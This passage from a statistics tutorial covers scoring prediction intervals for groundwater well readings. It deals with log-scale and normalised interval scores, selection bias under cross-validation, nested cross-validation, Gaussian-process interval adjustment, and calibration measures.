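The analyst should also list each reading's score and check how much the largest ones add to the total. If removing one reading changes which model scores best, the ranking is fragile. That reading may be a recording error, which the analyst should correct or remove for every model. If it is genuine, the chosen model's tails may be too thin.

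Discarding the worst scores is not a sound remedy, because it makes the score improper. If the analyst drops the worst tenth of the 90% interval scores, a forecaster with a normal predictive distribution gets the best expected result by reporting a central 81% interval, since some misses no longer count.

A few readings can dominate the total score even without outliers. Suppose the readings have a standard deviation of 0.5 in eleven wells and 10 in a twelfth. With correct 90% intervals and equal numbers of readings, the twelfth well accounts for 65% of the total interval score. It accounts for 97% of the total squared error. *Local scale invariance and robustness of proper scoring rules* (2019) proposes that a small error of a given size relative to the noise should worsen the score equally at every noise level. The logarithmic score has this property for normal forecasts. A standard deviation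 that is 20% too small worsens it by 0.058 on average, whether the true one is 0.5 or 10.

Equal weight isn't always desirable. The same paper notes that if each country's count depends on its population, this kind of invariance gives people in small countries more weight. Similarly, an authority that cares about total water supply may want its largest wells to count most.

### Scoring on a log scale

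One way to reduce the influence of large wells is to take logarithms of l, u and the observation before scoring. The honest interval is still the best report, but the penalties become relative. Suppose one well yields about 10 units a day and another about 100:

| Interval | Observation | Ordinary 90% score | Log-scale 90% score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 to 11 | 8 | 22 | 2.56 |
| 90 to 110 | 80 | 220 | 2.56 |

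An error on the log scale is close to a percentage error. *Combining models to generate consensus medium-term projections*, a study of COVID-19 forecasts for England, relates the log-scale error to the ordinary error divided by the average of the forecast and the observation. These two measures are 0.69 and 0.67 when the forecast is twice the observed value, and 1.10 and 1.00 when it is three times as large.

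*Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales* rescored forecasts from the European COVID-19 Forecast Hub on a log scale. This changed the model rankings noticeably and made scores more equal across countries, dates and targets. On the original scale, forecasts that overshot a peak scored much worse than forecasts that missed the next upturn. The difference was smaller on the log scale.

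Logarithms need positive quantities with a meaningful zero, such as yields, concentrations or case counts. They make no sense for a water level measured from an arbitrary reference point, because moving that point would change the scores. The analyst should choose the scale before seeing the results, based on which errors matter.

### Dividing by a reference

For water levels, the analyst can instead divide each well's scores by a constant, such as the standard deviation of its earlier readings. The score remains proper as long as the constant doesn't depend on the scored outcomes or the forecasts.

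Dividing each score by its own observation is a mistake, because it gives small outcomes extra weight. If the logarithm of the outcome is normal with standard deviation 0.5, forecasters get the best expected result by lowering both ends of the interval they believe by 22%.

One compromise is to divide by the average score of a reference model, such as the constant-level baseline. If every model predicts the same readings, using the same divisor for all of them leaves their ranking unchanged. The COVID-19 study for England uses the Forecast Hub's method of pairwise ratios, which also preserves the ranking within a round of forecasts. Averaging a separate ratio for each well is improper, as with other skill scores, but the distortion is small when each well has many readings.

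The wine study by Hallberg Szabadváry and Löfström left infinite intervals out of its averages. The ratings run only from 3 to 9, so a better solution is to replace each infinite interval with [3, 9], which always scores 6. The average scores then become 3.241 for ordinary least squares and 3.246 for the competing method, so the small advantage of least squares shrinks by about half. The analyst should treat such a fallback as part of the forecasting method.

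### The winner's score is too good

The chosen model's cross-validated score is optimistic because the analyst chose the model for having the lowest score, and it was lowest partly by luck. If all the candidates are equally good and their average scores vary independently by chance with a standard deviation of 0.2, the best of six looks 0.25 better than it is, and the best of 1,000 looks 0.65 better. For a true score of 8.5, those biases are 3% and 8%. Real candidates tend to share lucky and unlucky readings, so the bias is usually smaller.

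*Understanding predictive information criteria for Bayesian models* (2013) likewise describes the bias as small when comparing a few models but potentially large when choosing among very many, such as all subsets of many predictors. *Efficient estimation and correction of selection-induced bias with order statistics* (2023) estimates the bias in Bayesian cross-validation with the same kind of reasoning as the example, starting from how extreme the best of several noisy values is expected to be.

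The bias matters for the reported score, but *Comparison of Bayesian predictive methods for model selection* (2015) explains that selecting a model doesn't require unbiased scores. If every candidate's score were too low by 1, the ranking would be the same. But noise that differs between candidates can make a poor model look best.

To get an honest estimate, the analyst can put the whole procedure inside a second, outer cross-validation. For the well, it could work like this:

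1. Set aside eight of the forty readings.
2. Run ten-fold cross-validation on the other 32 to choose a degree from 0 to 5.
3. Refit the chosen degree to those 32 readings and score its intervals on the eight.
4. Repeat with a different eight until each reading has been outside once, then average the forty scores.

This takes 305 fits, compared with 60 for a single ten-fold comparison. The outer average estimates the performance of the selection procedure, which may choose different degrees in different rounds. If it picks degrees 1, 4, 2, 5 and 3, the analyst should report that the data don't determine the degree. The estimate is slightly pessimistic because each round uses only 32 of the forty readings for fitting. The published model comes from running the selection on all forty.

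The coverage and penalties reported for the chosen model should also come from the outer loop, since a model can be chosen partly because its narrow intervals happened to miss few readings. New data would be better, but quarterly readings add only four points a year. The outer loop corrects the estimate but doesn't improve the choice of model. For this reason, *Understanding predictive information criteria for Bayesian models* favors using cross-validation to understand fitted models rather than to choose among them.

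### Adjusting the intervals

If the chosen model's intervals still have the wrong coverage, the analyst can adjust them. Acharki, Bertoncello and Garnier do this for Gaussian processes in *Robust Prediction Interval estimation for Gaussian Processes by Cross-Validation method* (2021). Gaussian processes are flexible Bayesian models of an unknown function, with settings that control how far the function varies and how quickly it changes with each input.

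The method first fits the settings by maximum likelihood or by minimising leave-one-out squared error. It then adjusts them separately for each end of the interval. For the upper end of a 90% interval, it looks for settings under which 95% of the observations fall below their leave-one-out upper ends. Many settings achieve this, so it chooses the ones whose distribution is closest to that of the original fit. It does the same for the lower end, with 5% of the observations falling below their leave-one-out lower ends.

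In one test, the model predicts a spiky mathematical function of ten inputs, with 150 points held out. The table shows 90% intervals for two versions of the model, one that assumes no noise (correctly) and one that estimates it:

| Model and first fit | Coverage before | Width before | Coverage after | Width after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise, maximum likelihood | 92.7% | 0.46 | 90.0% | 0.44 |
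| No noise, squared error | 45.3% | 0.15 | 88.0% | 0.43 |
| Estimated noise, maximum likelihood | 99.3% | 0.65 | 92.0% | 0.23 |
| Estimated noise, squared error | 100% | 1.19 | 85.3% | 0.23 |

Before the adjustment, the two fits without noise both explained 94.7% of the variance but had very different coverage. Similarly, in an application to about 1,850 gas wells, gradient boosting, a machine-learning method, made the best point predictions of three models, but its 80% intervals covered only 49.8% of outcomes.

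A fully Bayesian treatment averaged over the uncertainty in the settings, but this didn't solve the problem because averaging over a model's parameters doesn't correct its assumptions. The treatment took more than four hours, and with estimated noise its intervals still covered 99.6% of outcomes and were about as wide as those from maximum likelihood.

Adjusting the intervals to match the target coverage on the training data doesn't guarantee that coverage on new data. Here coverage was 85.3%, about two standard errors below the target. The adjustment also targets only overall coverage, so it could leave summer intervals too narrow and winter ones too wide. Because it uses the held-out errors, the analyst should include it in the outer loop before scoring the adjusted intervals.

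### Other measures of calibration

Wibbeke, Rohjans and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Quality of the Quantified Uncertainty*, compared the interval score with other measures of uncertainty by fitting ensembles of neural networks to 16 real and 10 synthetic data sets and ranking the data sets by each measure. The interval score gave much the same ranking as root mean squared error, the logarithmic score and the CRPS. Measures that compare stated probabilities with observed frequencies often gave different rankings. When they applied four standard methods for adjusting uncertainty, at least one measure improved and another got worse in nearly every case. An analyst who picks a measure after seeing the results could therefore make almost any adjustment look successful.

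They also deliberately damaged simulated forecasts, and counted a measure as detecting the damage if it worsened by at least 3%. The interval score generally failed to detect standard deviations that were 10% too small, because in theory this fault raises the expected 95% score by only 2.2% for normal outcomes. A measure that is close to zero for a good forecast passes a 3% threshold much more easily. The result confirms that the interval score is a weak test for slight overconfidence, but the choice of threshold exaggerates the difference between it and such measures.

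In another test, Wibbeke and colleagues multiplied every predicted mean by 0.9, and the interval score often improved. They treat this as a flaw in the score, but the predictions may really have improved. They had created each prediction by adding noise to the true value, and multiplying such predictions by 0.9 lowers their expected squared error whenever the average squared true value is less than 19 times the noise variance.

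Some researchers found the coverage width-based criterion the most reliable measure. It multiplies the average interval width by a factor that grows rapidly when coverage falls below the target. But intervals of zero width get a perfect value of zero however often they miss, so the criterion is unsuitable for choosing a model.

Their main recommendation is the expected normalized calibration error. It sorts the predictions into bins by their stated standard deviation, then compares the typical stated standard deviation with the typical error in each bin. This helps find predictions whose stated uncertainty is wrong, but it can't replace the interval score, because a forecaster who always gives the same wide, calibrated interval gets a nearly perfect value. It also needs more data than the well's forty readings, since Wibbeke and colleagues suggest about 100 observations per bin.
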